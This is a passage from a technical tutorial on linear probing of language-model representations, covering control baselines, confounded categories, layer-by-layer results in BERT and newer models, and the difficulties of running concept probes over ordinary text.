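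A comparison with a reset model measures only the effect of training the parts that were reset. Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word embeddings as input, so their comparison measures the effect of training the later layers. Measuring the effect of training the whole model would require a full reset. A linear probe on the untrained network tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second contextual layer. This small difference may understate what that layer adds, because the probe on the untrained network may have relied more on recognising individual words. It also got about 76% of the random tags right, compared with about 65% for the probe on ELMo's second layer.

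A full reset gives every wordpiece in BERT a random vector unrelated to those of other pieces. If a test word is a single piece, its vector therefore doesn't help the place-name probe classify it. Longer words may share pieces with the training words, such as a final "land", and the probe can also use the number of pieces in any word. So if the probe scores 62% on the untrained model, with a balanced and sufficiently large test set, the excess over 50% comes from how the tokenizer splits words. Changing the negative examples can remove this excess, but improving the probe can't.

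### Sibling categories

A probe can beat all these baselines and still respond to a broader category than the intended one. For example, if the positives are emotion words such as "joy", "anger", "nostalgia" and "shame", and the negatives are random words, then all the positives are abstract nouns but few of the negatives are. The probe may have learned to recognise abstract nouns, and no surface baseline would expose this because abstractness depends on a word's meaning.

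A probe trained to detect emotion words may instead respond to a broader category, such as abstract nouns. Researchers can check this by running the trained probe on sibling categories, which are other members of the broader category. Here, these are abstract nouns that don't name feelings, such as "justice", "theory" and "velocity". If the probe labels most of them as emotions, it is mainly responding to abstractness. Researchers can then train a new probe with such words as the negatives. A high score on unseen words would show that the vectors also distinguish feelings from other abstractions, even if the first probe didn't use that distinction.

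A low score is harder to interpret, because the closer the siblings are, the more of them have doubtful labels. People may reasonably disagree about whether "courage", "patience" or "boredom" names an emotion, and no probe can do well on labels that are partly arbitrary. It helps to have two people label the siblings independently and to drop the words they disagree on.

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, ran into this problem while testing whether word2vec vectors capture properties of things, such as having wheels. They began with a dataset in which 30 people listed the properties of each of 638 concepts. It contained few reliable negatives because people leave out obvious properties. For example, the participants described a falcon as a bird but not as an animal.

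Sommerauer and Fokkens first added negative examples for the property "has wheels" by reasoning that food, for example, almost certainly has none. These negatives were mostly foods, animals and plants, so a classifier could separate them from cars and bicycles by recognising vehicles. They then searched the vector space around words such as "car", "sledge" and "ship" for close neighbours, and asked crowd workers whether each thing has wheels. A sledge is a good negative example because it is a vehicle without wheels.

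Sommerauer and Fokkens also compared their classifiers with a method that could use only overall similarity. It averaged the vectors of the known positives and accepted the words closest to that average. If both methods do well, the property may just coincide with a category, as having a beak mostly coincides with being a bird, but if only the classifier does well, the vectors probably contain the property itself. The similarity method had an advantage, because they reported its results using whichever number of accepted words worked best for each property.

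They found what they call preliminary evidence that the vectors capture properties that affect how things interact with the world, such as being dangerous, but not perceptual properties such as colour. The datasets were small, and they tested one word at a time while training on all the others, so words closely related to each test word remained in the training data. Researchers who use word lists can still use neighbours as negative examples and similarity as a baseline.

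Errors in more recent models also show why siblings are needed. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for categories at several levels, such as China, Eastern Asia and Asia. They assigned each item to the category whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, this method correctly placed the Chinese city of Leping in Eastern Asia and Asia, but put it in India instead of China. It also correctly classified the New York Times Company as a company, but as a consumer goods company instead of a media company.

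These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are, but they do show that testing only against distant negatives can hide them. A probe that confused Chinese cities with Indian ones would still look excellent if the negatives were African towns or vegetables. The method can also succeed with a narrow category and fail with a broader one. It correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean, but then classified it as a fish.

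In the false-positive experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, probes trained without any examples of an object came within seven points of ordinary probes. The same test can be applied to word lists. A researcher runs the place probe over the whole vocabulary, collects the words it wrongly classifies as places, such as "Einstein" and "Norwegian", and trains a second probe with those words as the positives. If the second probe identifies real places almost as well as the first, much of the original 90% could have come from things that usually accompany places.

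Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to repair their probes. If v is the direction of the ordinary probe and u that of the second one, both of length 1, they computed

v′ = v − (v·u)u

which removes from v everything that points along u. At their average cosine similarity of 0.62, this takes away 38% of the squared length of v. For cars, they used each direction to generate images that match it. The images for v showed traces of vegetation and road, and those for v′ showed far fewer.

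The subtraction may also remove part of the concept, since the false positives resemble the real examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that subtraction is only worth doing if it works better than adding the misleading examples to the negatives and retraining. With words, adding them takes a few minutes, so that is the obvious first step.

### When the confound is identical to the label

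In the cases so far, the cue and the category overlap only partly, so the right test words can separate them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a case where they coincide completely. Some researchers had taken high probe accuracy as a sign that language models represent different kinds of reasoning differently. Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, meant to test deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation respectively. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

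The probe may equally well have identified the benchmark. Each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, with its own vocabulary, subject matter and style, and one benchmark offered two answers per problem while the others offered four. Using only the number of answers, a rule that assigns all two-answer problems to their benchmark and all four-answer problems to one of the other two gets 66.7% right, although Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3% for a probe given that number. The probe on the hidden vectors was still nearly perfect among the four-answer problems alone, so it must also have used other differences between the benchmarks.

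They then tried to remove the format from the vectors. They used ridge regression to predict each hidden vector from the benchmark it came from, the number of answers and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the residuals. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

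The fall to chance proves less than it seems to, because "which benchmark" and "which kind of reasoning" are the same label under two names. Regressing a vector on its own class label amounts to subtracting the class average, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty. Afterwards every class has an average of zero. For two balanced classes, the condition for the best weights from the section on linear readability is

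λw = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) rᵢ

with residuals rᵢ in place of hidden vectors. If w = 0, every pᵢ is 0.5, and the right-hand side is a quarter of the difference between the two class averages, which is zero. So w = 0 satisfies the condition, and since the loss has a single minimum, the best probe ignores the vectors and guesses. The same argument works for three classes. The accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if Qwen3-14B had a perfectly genuine representation of deduction.

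Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove real information along with the format. They suggest repeating it with only the number of answers and the response length, but leave that to future work. Their more basic point, which doesn't depend on the regression, is that with only one benchmark for each kind of reasoning, even a very high score can't show whether a probe detects the reasoning or the benchmark.

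A word list can accidentally make a category identical to a spelling feature. In a version of BERT that distinguishes upper and lower case, if the place names are capitalised and the negatives are lower-case, "begins with a capital" picks out the same words as "is a place". Subtracting the effect of capital letters would then reduce the probe's accuracy to 50%, which might suggest that BERT has no information about places. The researcher needs different negatives when the overlap is complete. If it is only partial, the subtraction can be informative, provided the researcher estimates the effect of capital letters on the training words alone.

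## How the result changes from layer to layer

Researchers usually plot the probe's test accuracy at each of BERT's 13 layers. Layer 0, the input embedding, is the baseline. In the place-name example, suppose the probe classifies 50 of the 60 test words correctly at layer 0 and 54 at layer 8. The input embedding alone gives 83% accuracy, so the later layers account for little of the 90% at layer 8. BERT learned something about places during training, but it stored much of that information in the wordpieces' fixed vectors.

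The layer 0 baseline can be very high. When Tenney and colleagues tested parts of speech in BERT, their probe already got 89% of the tags right at layer 0. Without this comparison, a score of 95% at a higher layer would have looked like evidence that BERT uses the rest of the sentence to determine parts of speech, although most words can be tagged without it.

Probe accuracy can rise above its layer 0 value because later layers bring in information from neighbouring words or combine the pieces of a split word. Neither applies to a single-piece word fed in alone. Its vector at every later layer is a fixed function of its vector at layer 0, so by the data-processing inequality the later layers can't add information about the category. Accuracy can still rise if they rearrange the existing information so that a linear boundary separates the words better. A fall in accuracy means the category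 has become harder for a linear probe to read, but BERT may still encode it.

### What a sentence adds to one word

A 2021 blog post, *Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 2*, shows what context adds, using the word "pack" in sentences from film and television subtitles. Each use is hand-labelled as a verb ("to pack one's bags") or a noun ("a pack of wild dogs"). The post trains a linear classifier on half of the uses and tests it on the other half. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random use of one kind above a random use of the other, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

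At layer 0, the classifier scored 0.5, because the vector for "pack" differs between sentences only by its position, and position didn't help. After the first layer, the score was close to 1 and stayed there. A classifier that received the layer-0 vectors of "pack" and its two neighbours scored 1. The information was therefore in the sentence from the start, and the first layer copied enough of it into the vector for "pack" for the classifier to use.

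Results also improved over the first few layers when the test used no trained classifier. This test checked whether two uses of the same kind have closer vectors than two uses of different kinds. Its results were no better than chance at layer 0 and levelled off after the first few layers. Results were similar for four other words, "stalk", "stem", "box" and "cuff".

The noun "pack" is easy to tell from the verb, since the word just before it is often "a" for the noun and "to" for the verb. Telling a river bank from a bank that lends money may depend on words further away, and might take more layers.

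### Semantic classes in BERT-base

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on BERT-base. They used the words, sentences and 34 semantic classes of WIKI-PSE. "Airheads", for example, belongs to the food class when it means the sweet and to the art class when it means the film. They took up to 100 sentences for each combination of word and class, which gave them 2.2 million sentences for 35,399 training words and 2.7 million for 44,250 test words.

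They trained one yes-or-no probe for each class at each layer. The probes were small neural networks with 1,024 hidden units, so the scores measure what a nonlinear probe can detect. Logistic regression would probably score somewhat lower, as it did on WIKI-PSE's static vectors, and its scores might change differently from layer to layer.

A combination such as "airheads" as food counted as correct if the food probe was right in at least half of its sentences. This kept words with many sentences from dominating the result. Zhao and colleagues then pooled the decisions of all 34 probes into one F1 score.

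They also tested averaged vectors. Here they averaged all of a word's vectors at one layer, and the probes had to find every class that the word has. These are the F1 scores on the test words:

| Layer | Each occurrence | Average over occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not tested | 0.652 |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.744 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| 6 | 0.777 | 0.788 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.802 |
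| 10 | 0.828 | 0.809 |
| 12 | 0.831 | 0.806 |

Zhao and colleagues number the layers starting from the output of BERT's first processing step, so their "layer 0" is layer 1 in the table. They describe BERT's best F1 as almost 85%, but their detailed results peak at 0.831 on the test words and 0.836 on the validation words.

For single occurrences, the score rises at every layer, but more and more slowly. The largest increase, 4 points, comes between layers 1 and 2 (layers 0 and 1 in Zhao and colleagues' numbering). About half of the total rise occurs by layer 4, and the top two layers together add only 0.003. Zhao and colleagues suggest that those two layers mainly serve BERT's training task of predicting hidden words.

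The left column has no true layer-0 baseline, and the 0.652 in the right column can't serve as one because the two columns are for different tasks. Zhao and colleagues do report other baselines. Averaging the layer-0 vectors of all the wordpieces in the sentence, which ignores word order, scored 0.670. Averaging fastText's static vectors scored 0.707, and even averaging random vectors, one assigned to each word, scored 0.630.

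The random vectors hold no meaning, but a probe can learn from them which words tend to occur near foods or near people. At layer 1, BERT does only slightly better than the random vectors. It overtakes the fastText average at layer 3, by only 0.001, so the evidence that BERT does more than collect the surrounding words comes from the layers above layer 3.

In a further experiment, BERT received anywhere from no surrounding words to 32 on each side of the target word. The first few words brought most of the improvement. For example, in "The Azande speak Zande", the probe has to classify "Zande" as a language, not a people. It failed when BERT received only "Zande", but succeeded with two words on each side, which included "speak".

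Without surrounding words, all layers did about equally badly, and the curve that rose from 0.645 to 0.831 with context is nearly flat. This condition is the closest to feeding in a word list one word at a time, so a flat curve from isolated words is weak evidence about what BERT's layers do with sentences.

Some errors remained at every layer. One sentence mentions only that an actor "had been in Goodfellas", and the probes did not classify the title as a film. The probes also misclassified some rare words. BERT splits "glutamate" into "g", "lu", "tama" and "te", and the probes did not classify it as biology even though the sentence mentions brain development.

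In the right-hand column, by contrast, the first layer raises the score from 0.652 to 0.744, more than the next nine layers combined. The best averages also score higher than the static vectors trained on WIKI-PSE's own text, which scored 0.787. Zhao and colleagues infer that BERT's success may come more from its powerful learning architecture than from representing each word in its context.

That inference seems too strong. An average over a word's sentences still contains information from those sentences, which layer 0 lacks, and more layers didn't help when BERT received the word without a sentence. The averages do show that a single vector per word can retain much of what BERT extracts from context.

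A layer curve also applies only to one version of a model. Zhao and colleagues trained BERT further on specific tasks (fine-tuning) and then reused the old probes. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the top layer's F1 on the validation words dropped from 0.835 to 0.072. New probes trained on the fine-tuned model reached 0.735, so most of the information about classes was still there, but arranged in a way the old probes couldn't detect. The lower layers changed much less.

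### Why studies disagree about the best layer

Vulić and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about depth. They also built one vector per word from BERT-base, averaging over up to 100 sentences, and found that knowledge about word types is mostly in the lower layers. These are some of their scores:

| Layer | Similarity of English words | English analogies | Translation, English and German |
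|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.503 | 0.220 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.285 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.393 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.199 | 0.311 |
| 12 | 0.390 | 0.229 | 0.287 |

The first column is the correlation with people's ratings of how similar two words are, the second is the share of analogies solved, and the third is a score for finding the right translation, where 1 is perfect. On every task tested layer by layer, the best layer was between 1 and 5. The best average of several lower layers did better than any single layer.

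The scoring method may explain the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. Both groups averaged over many sentences, so the number of sentences can't explain it. Zhao and colleagues trained a probe, which can give no weight to information irrelevant to the category. Vulić and colleagues compared vectors directly on these tasks, after at most a linear mapping between two languages, so everything in the vectors affected the score. If the upper layers add a lot of information unrelated to a word's general meaning, it will lower the scores from direct comparison but may not lower a trained probe's. The tasks also differ, since deciding that "Zande" is a language is a coarser judgement than rating how similar two ordinary words are.

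The number of sentences does matter in other comparisons. According to *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020), Bommasani and colleagues found that later layers do better when a word's vector is averaged over many sentences. A simple model shows how this can happen.

Suppose that a probe reduces each vector to one number, which averages d for places and −d for other words. It varies between words of the same class with variance b², and between sentences for the same word with variance c². Averaging over n sentences shrinks the second variance to c²/n. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probe's accuracy is

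Φ(d / √(b² + c²/n))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Now take two layers with invented values, both with b = 1. The lower one has d = 1 and c = 0.5. The upper one separates the classes more widely, with d = 1.5, but its vectors depend far more on the sentence, with c = 3.

| Sentences averaged | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 68% |
| 100 | 84% | 92% |

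The best layer depends on the number of sentences used per word, even when the model and the words are the same. The upper layer has the clearer distinction, but variation between sentences hides it when there is only one sentence per word.

The curve also depends on whether the model is given words alone or in context. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiment, the curves for isolated words varied more and peaked later. The curves for words in context were flatter, and much of the network stayed within 80% to 90% of the best score. Changing the input altered the curves about as much as switching models did.

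Vulić and colleagues also found a clear difference between layers with isolated words, but the lower layers scored higher. Averaging the layers up to layer 6 gave a similarity score of 0.561, compared with 0.218 for the top six layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff trained probes, while Vulić and colleagues compared the vectors directly, which again suggests that the results differ because of the scoring method.

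The last layer was never the best for any feature in any model that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested. However, this result depends on their main measure, a version of selectivity that subtracts the R² of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. On unseen words that R² is negative (between −0.58 and −0.01), so subtracting it raises a layer's score, and does so most where the probe overfits the shuffled ratings most.

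Using selectivity instead of plain R² changes the curves a lot for BERT-style models. The last fifth of the network contained 7.4% of the best layers by selectivity and 29.7% by plain R². For models that generate text, the share was below 1% by either measure, so the advice not to rely on the final layers is safer for those models.

Tikhomirova and Wulff also found a similar order of features across models, with word frequency most readable in earlier layers and concreteness and pleasantness in later ones. This order is based on averages over broad peaks, and many of the features are correlated.

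### Does BERT follow a pipeline?

An order from surface features to meaning fits a well-known claim by Tenney and colleagues that BERT's layers roughly follow the steps of older language software. That software often worked as a pipeline in which one program labelled the parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones labelled names, worked out who did what to whom, and resolved coreference.

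Their evidence came from two measures, mainly on BERT-large, which has 24 layers. For the first, they gave a probe a weighted mixture of the vectors from all the layers, h⁽⁰⁾ to h⁽²⁴⁾,

h = γ (s₀h⁽⁰⁾ + s₁h⁽¹⁾ + … + s₂₄h⁽²⁴⁾)

and let it learn the weights s, which are positive and add up to 1, and the overall scale γ. The average layer, Σ l·sₗ, shows where the probe found its most useful input.

For the second measure, they trained a probe on layer 0 alone, then on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to all 25. The gain from layer l is

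Δₗ = F1 with layers 0 to l − F1 with layers 0 to l−1

and the expected layer is Σ l·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ, summed over layers 1 to 24. It estimates how far up the network a typical example becomes solvable, leaving out the examples already solved at layer 0.

On both measures, Tenney and colleagues reported that parts of speech came first, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles and coreference. But the measures put these tasks at different depths, with most of the gains in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The researchers think that shallow cues are enough to guess many examples early, and that harder ones need more layers. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network.

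Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, argue that this spread undermines the claim. If a task's gains are equal at all 24 layers, its expected layer is

(1 + 2 + … + 24) / 24 = 12.5

If a task's gains are equal over the first four layers and zero afterwards, its average layer, weighted by gain, is 2.5. A task that also gains in later layers has a higher average, so it looks "deeper" even though it improves just as early. In Tenney and colleagues' results, every task had its largest gain in the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in layer 1.

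Niu and colleagues then tested the order statistically. A task's expected layer correlated strongly with its place in the pipeline (0.93), but how concentrated its gains were also correlated strongly, in the opposite direction (−0.87). The average layer from the learned weights correlated only weakly (0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks). The data therefore fit a model in which grammar and meaning are both present in every layer, with meaning spread more evenly.

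Jawahar and colleagues (2019) probed BERT-base with ten tasks and placed surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. In a later re-examination of their study, the rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in that order was 0.60. It fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. Which layer scored best also meant little for some tasks. For predicting tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

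Niu and colleagues built their own probe, which learns how much attention to give each layer and each word in a given sentence. It again gave more attention to lower layers on the surface tasks, but the other tasks were hard to tell apart by layer. The layer with the most attention also varied from sentence to sentence and with the random seed used to train the probe.

None of this proves that BERT's layers follow no order. Correlations over eight or ten tasks are imprecise, so a weak one could still reflect a real but modest trend. Their new probe also uses attention weights as a sign of where information is, which they acknowledge is controversial. The evidence still supports a distinction between surface features and everything else, but the finer sequence lacks good support. A place-name probe that peaks at layer 8 therefore doesn't show that BERT handles meaning at that layer.

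### Word identity and inflection in newer models

Li and Subramani trained probes to predict two properties of a word in a sentence: its lemma, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They plotted the results by layer for all 25 of their models, the largest of which have around 8 billion parameters. Their paper, first released in 2025 and for a time titled *Echoes of BERT*, appeared at ACL in July 2026 under its original main title.

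In English, a linear probe predicted inflection with 90% to 98% accuracy at all the depths they list, in every model. For BERT-base, accuracy was 93.4% at layer 0, peaked at 97.7% halfway up and ended at 95.1%. The lemma was different. These are the accuracies of linear probes in percent, by depth in the network:

| Model | Layer 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
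| GPT-2 Small | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |

Li and Subramani conclude that word identity is prominent in early layers and weakens with depth. This describes BERT and GPT-2 well, but in Llama and Qwen accuracy falls less and partly recovers after the middle layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dip when linear probes identify the input token, and warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from words to meanings.

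Predicting lemmas differs from predicting categories because a probe can only predict lemmas that appeared in its training data. The task measures how easily a probe can recognise individual words, and the control tasks confirm this. In BERT-base, accuracy on random labels fell from 76.4% at layer 0 to 40.6% at the last layer. Accuracy on real lemmas fell by almost the same amount, so selectivity barely changed, from 9.4 to 10.1 points.

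When the same words appear in training and test, a probe can score well by memorising their labels. Memorising is easiest in the lowest layers, so it raises their accuracy the most. In an extreme case, a layer-0 probe on Llama-3-8B predicted inflection with 91.2% accuracy, but a probe trained on random labels reached 87.1%. Using 91.2% as a baseline would make the later layers look almost unnecessary. Testing only on words that were not in the training set removes the advantage from memorising.

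Li and Subramani also trained nonlinear probes, small neural networks with 64 hidden units, on the same vectors, and the results were mostly similar. In most models and layers, the nonlinear probes were no more selective than the linear ones, and often less so. They sometimes predicted lemmas more accurately, but they also memorised random labels better. The main exception was Turkish, where the nonlinear probes were more selective in several model families, especially for lemmas. For the other languages, there is little sign that the upper layers encode word identity in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect, although a larger network might find more.

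The decline develops during training. In Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, lemma accuracy was higher in early versions of the model than in later ones, while inflection stayed easy to read throughout. As they train, these models apparently lose some of the information that identifies a word and keep what helps to predict the text.

The layer that best captures a word's meaning in BERT may not be a good guide to newer models. According to the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and got the best results around layers 6 to 8 of 32, whereas in BERT-style models the later layers are usually more informative. Tikhomirova and Wulff think both patterns are real and reflect the models' different designs, but they also found large differences between models of the same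 design.

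## From single words to running text

So far, the place-name probe has classified only words from a researcher's list. Researchers often want to run such a probe over ordinary text, to find passages about places or to monitor what a model's input is about. Emotion words best show why this is harder, because people often write about a feeling without naming it.

### Mention, meaning and implication

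Suppose that a researcher trains a probe on "envy", "jealousy" and similar words, with other nouns as negatives, and then runs it over these invented sentences:

| Sentence | Names envy | Describes someone's envy |
|---|---|---|
| The word "envy" has four letters. | yes | no |
| Envy kept him away from his brother's wedding. | yes | yes |
| She toured her friend's new house and could not bring herself to praise it. | no | yes |

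The first sentence mentions the word, the second uses it with its ordinary meaning, and the third implies the feeling. Philosophers call the difference between the first two the use–mention distinction. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) illustrates it with "Steve has five letters", which is true of the name but may be false if it means that a man called Steve has five pieces of mail.

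A word list labels "envy" as a positive wherever it occurs, so the probe has no training examples that distinguish mentioning the word from using it for its meaning. As with the noun and the verb "pack", layer 0 can't separate the two cases, but higher layers may. A researcher would need labelled sentences to train a probe on the difference.

The third sentence contains none of the listed words, so the probe can respond to it only if the context shifts BERT's vectors for words such as "friend" or "praise" along the direction that separates "envy" from other nouns. Even high accuracy on held-out words is not evidence of such a shift.

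Negation is a further complication. In "She felt no envy," the word has its usual meaning, but the feeling is absent. A probe should respond to this sentence if the researcher is looking for the topic of envy, but not if the researcher is looking for envious people.

### What changes between training and use

A list of nouns contains no commas, no "the" and few stray word fragments, all of which are common in running text. Logistic regression still returns a probability for every vector, and for vectors unlike any in its training set, that probability may be close to arbitrary. Adding negative examples from running text to the training set helps.

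If the probe was trained on vectors averaged over many sentences, the vectors in running text will also be noisier than its training data, because each comes from a single sentence. This can lower accuracy a lot in the upper layers, where vectors depend more on the surrounding sentence.

The choice of vector also changes. A listed word has its own vector, but a sentence has one for every wordpiece. To classify a sentence, researchers use the last vector, average all of them, or score each one and keep the highest score. Keeping the highest score increases false alarms. If a probe wrongly responds to 5% of unrelated words, and its errors are independent, it responds to at least one word in 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of unrelated 20-word sentences. Averaging can miss a relevant phrase in a long text, because one phrase has little effect on the average.

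The threshold also depends on the mix of positives and negatives. Half the words on the place-name list are places, so a threshold of p = 0.5 suits text in which half the words are places. A well-calibrated probe trained on such a list satisfies

p / (1 − p) = P(h | place) / P(h | other)

If a share π of the words in a text are places, Bayes' theorem multiplies these odds by π / (1 − π). With π = 0.01 the factor is 1/99, so a word is more likely than not to be a place only when p is above 0.99. This correction assumes that the places and other words in the text resemble those on the lists. They often don't, so it is safer to choose the threshold using labelled sentences from the kind of text the probe will run on.

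### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a probe is right on 95% of positives and 95% of negatives, and that 1% of the words in a text belong to the category. Of 10,000 words, 100 belong to it and 9,900 don't. The probe finds 95 of the 100, but it also responds to 495 of the others, so only 95 of its 590 alarms are right, or 16%. For recall r and a false-alarm rate f among the negatives,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

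If 10% of the words belonged to the category, 68% of the probe's detections would be correct. If only 0.1% did, about 2% of the detections would be correct. Balanced accuracy would be 95% in every case.

The place-name probe flagged 28 of 30 place names and 4 of 30 other words. In text where 1% of words are place names, only about 7% of the words it flagged would be place names. To raise that to half at the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 13% to below 1%. Thirty negative test words are too few to confirm a rate that low, because even with no errors on them, the Wilson interval extends to 11%. A test set for a detector therefore needs far more negatives than positives, and negatives are easy to get from ordinary text.

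*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of rare positives for 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training passages that incorporate it, and another 72 passages served as negatives. The test passages included hard negatives, which use an ambiguous word in a sense unrelated to the concept.

The table gives averages over the four layers. AUROC is the probability that a random positive passage scores higher than a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the ratio of positive to negative passages. The last column shows F1 after Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative passages.

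| Method | AUROC | F1, half positive | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Prompted language model | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

AxBench introduces ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden vectors into many features without using labels, had an F1 of 0.74, close to the 0.67 that a classifier would get by always answering yes. The automatic description attached to each feature was part of the problem, because using the labelled training passages to choose features instead raised the autoencoder's AUROC to 0.917.

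The first three methods are statistically indistinguishable by AUROC, and all three detect rare concepts much better than prompting or counting words. Wu and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse.

Word counts alone still reach an AUROC of 0.914, so vocabulary is enough to detect most of these concepts. The passages had to incorporate the concept, and the procedure doesn't appear to forbid naming it. *AXBENCH* is therefore good evidence that linear methods can detect a concept that a text discusses, but it provides little evidence about implied concepts. It also trains its probes on vectors from whole passages, which makes their task easier than that of a probe trained on isolated words.

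### Sentences labelled by people

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) uses 2,000 human-labelled sentences for each of three topics in company reports and news: environmental, social and governance matters. Some sentences come from a keyword search, which also returns false matches, such as "green" in a sentence about a traffic light.

The best linear probe had an F1 of 0.733, compared with 0.128 for a classifier that received only the share of a sentence's words found on a 16-word governance list. That list is short, and a classifier using all the words and word pairs in a sentence came much closer to the probe, with 85.6% accuracy against 86.4%. The probe led this classifier by about 6 to 7 percentage points on the other two topics. It also outperformed asking the same model a yes-or-no question about the sentence, by an average of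 6.1 points across four models.

The best way of combining the vectors depended on the topic. The last vector worked best for environmental sentences, and the maximum over all vectors worked best for the other two topics. Hazenoot and colleagues then assembled ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of relevant sentences. The score from averaged vectors tracked that number most closely, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever method had classified single sentences best. Averaging may therefore suit researchers measuring how much of a text concerns a topic, even if another method is better at finding single relevant sentences.

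### Texts that imply a concept

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) created texts to imply a concept without naming it. They chose four concepts, ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and defined each one. They defined envy, for instance, as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage.

The dataset began with 30,000 templates of one to three sentences from old books. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text in which the concept is present and one in which it is absent, both imitating the template's sentence structure. In one pair for envy, the first text has a narrator who scrolls through someone's flawless selfies and closes the laptop, suppressing a sigh. In the second, the narrator admires a profile picture and leaves a heartfelt comment. The settings varied, from sport to politics, so that the subject matter would not reveal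 the label.

Abdelwahab and colleagues relabelled every text with a second GPT-4o prompt and kept only pairs whose two labels differed. They also removed any pair containing an obvious word, such as "envious" or "jealousy" for envy and "aspire" for ambition. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels 92% to 98% of the time, though for ambition and envy the check left out the texts on which people disagreed most.

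Linear probes were trained on seven models from the Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The table shows test accuracies for Llama-3-8B, in percent, using the vector of the last token. The final column is for a probe that received only 80 numbers per text instead of 4,096.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 | Layer 32, 80 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 81 | 91 | 92 | 88 |
| Investigation | 83 | 90 | 92 | 87 |
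| Democracy | 79 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Envy | 84 | 95 | 94 | 87 |

Accuracy was close to 50% at layer 0, where the last token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the text. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, did almost as well in its last layer as Llama-3-8B, with 87% to 95%. GPT-4o supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o more directly than agreement with people.

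As controls, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on randomised labels or on vectors from randomised input, then tested them on the real data. Accuracy fell to about 50% in both cases, which they take as evidence that the probes rely on information in the model. But these controls should give about 50% whatever the probes normally rely on, as random labels do under a word-disjoint split. The controls therefore can't distinguish a probe that detects ambition from one that detects words common in texts about ambition.

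When they averaged the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens in a text, a probe for ambition reached 87%. These vectors contain no context and averaging them discards word order, so the probe must have relied on vocabulary. Filtering out the obvious words made the task harder, but the filter did not cover words like "aim", and one positive example has a character who aims to reach a million followers. The instructions for negatives also ruled out the opposite of the concept, so the probe never had to distinguish an ambitious character from one who has given up.

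Abdelwahab and colleagues also tested how the probe's output changes as a text grows. For each concept, they had GPT-4o write 50 stories of 32 sentences, in which only the two sentences linking the three paragraphs imply the concept. They fed each story to the model and applied the probe to each word's vector.

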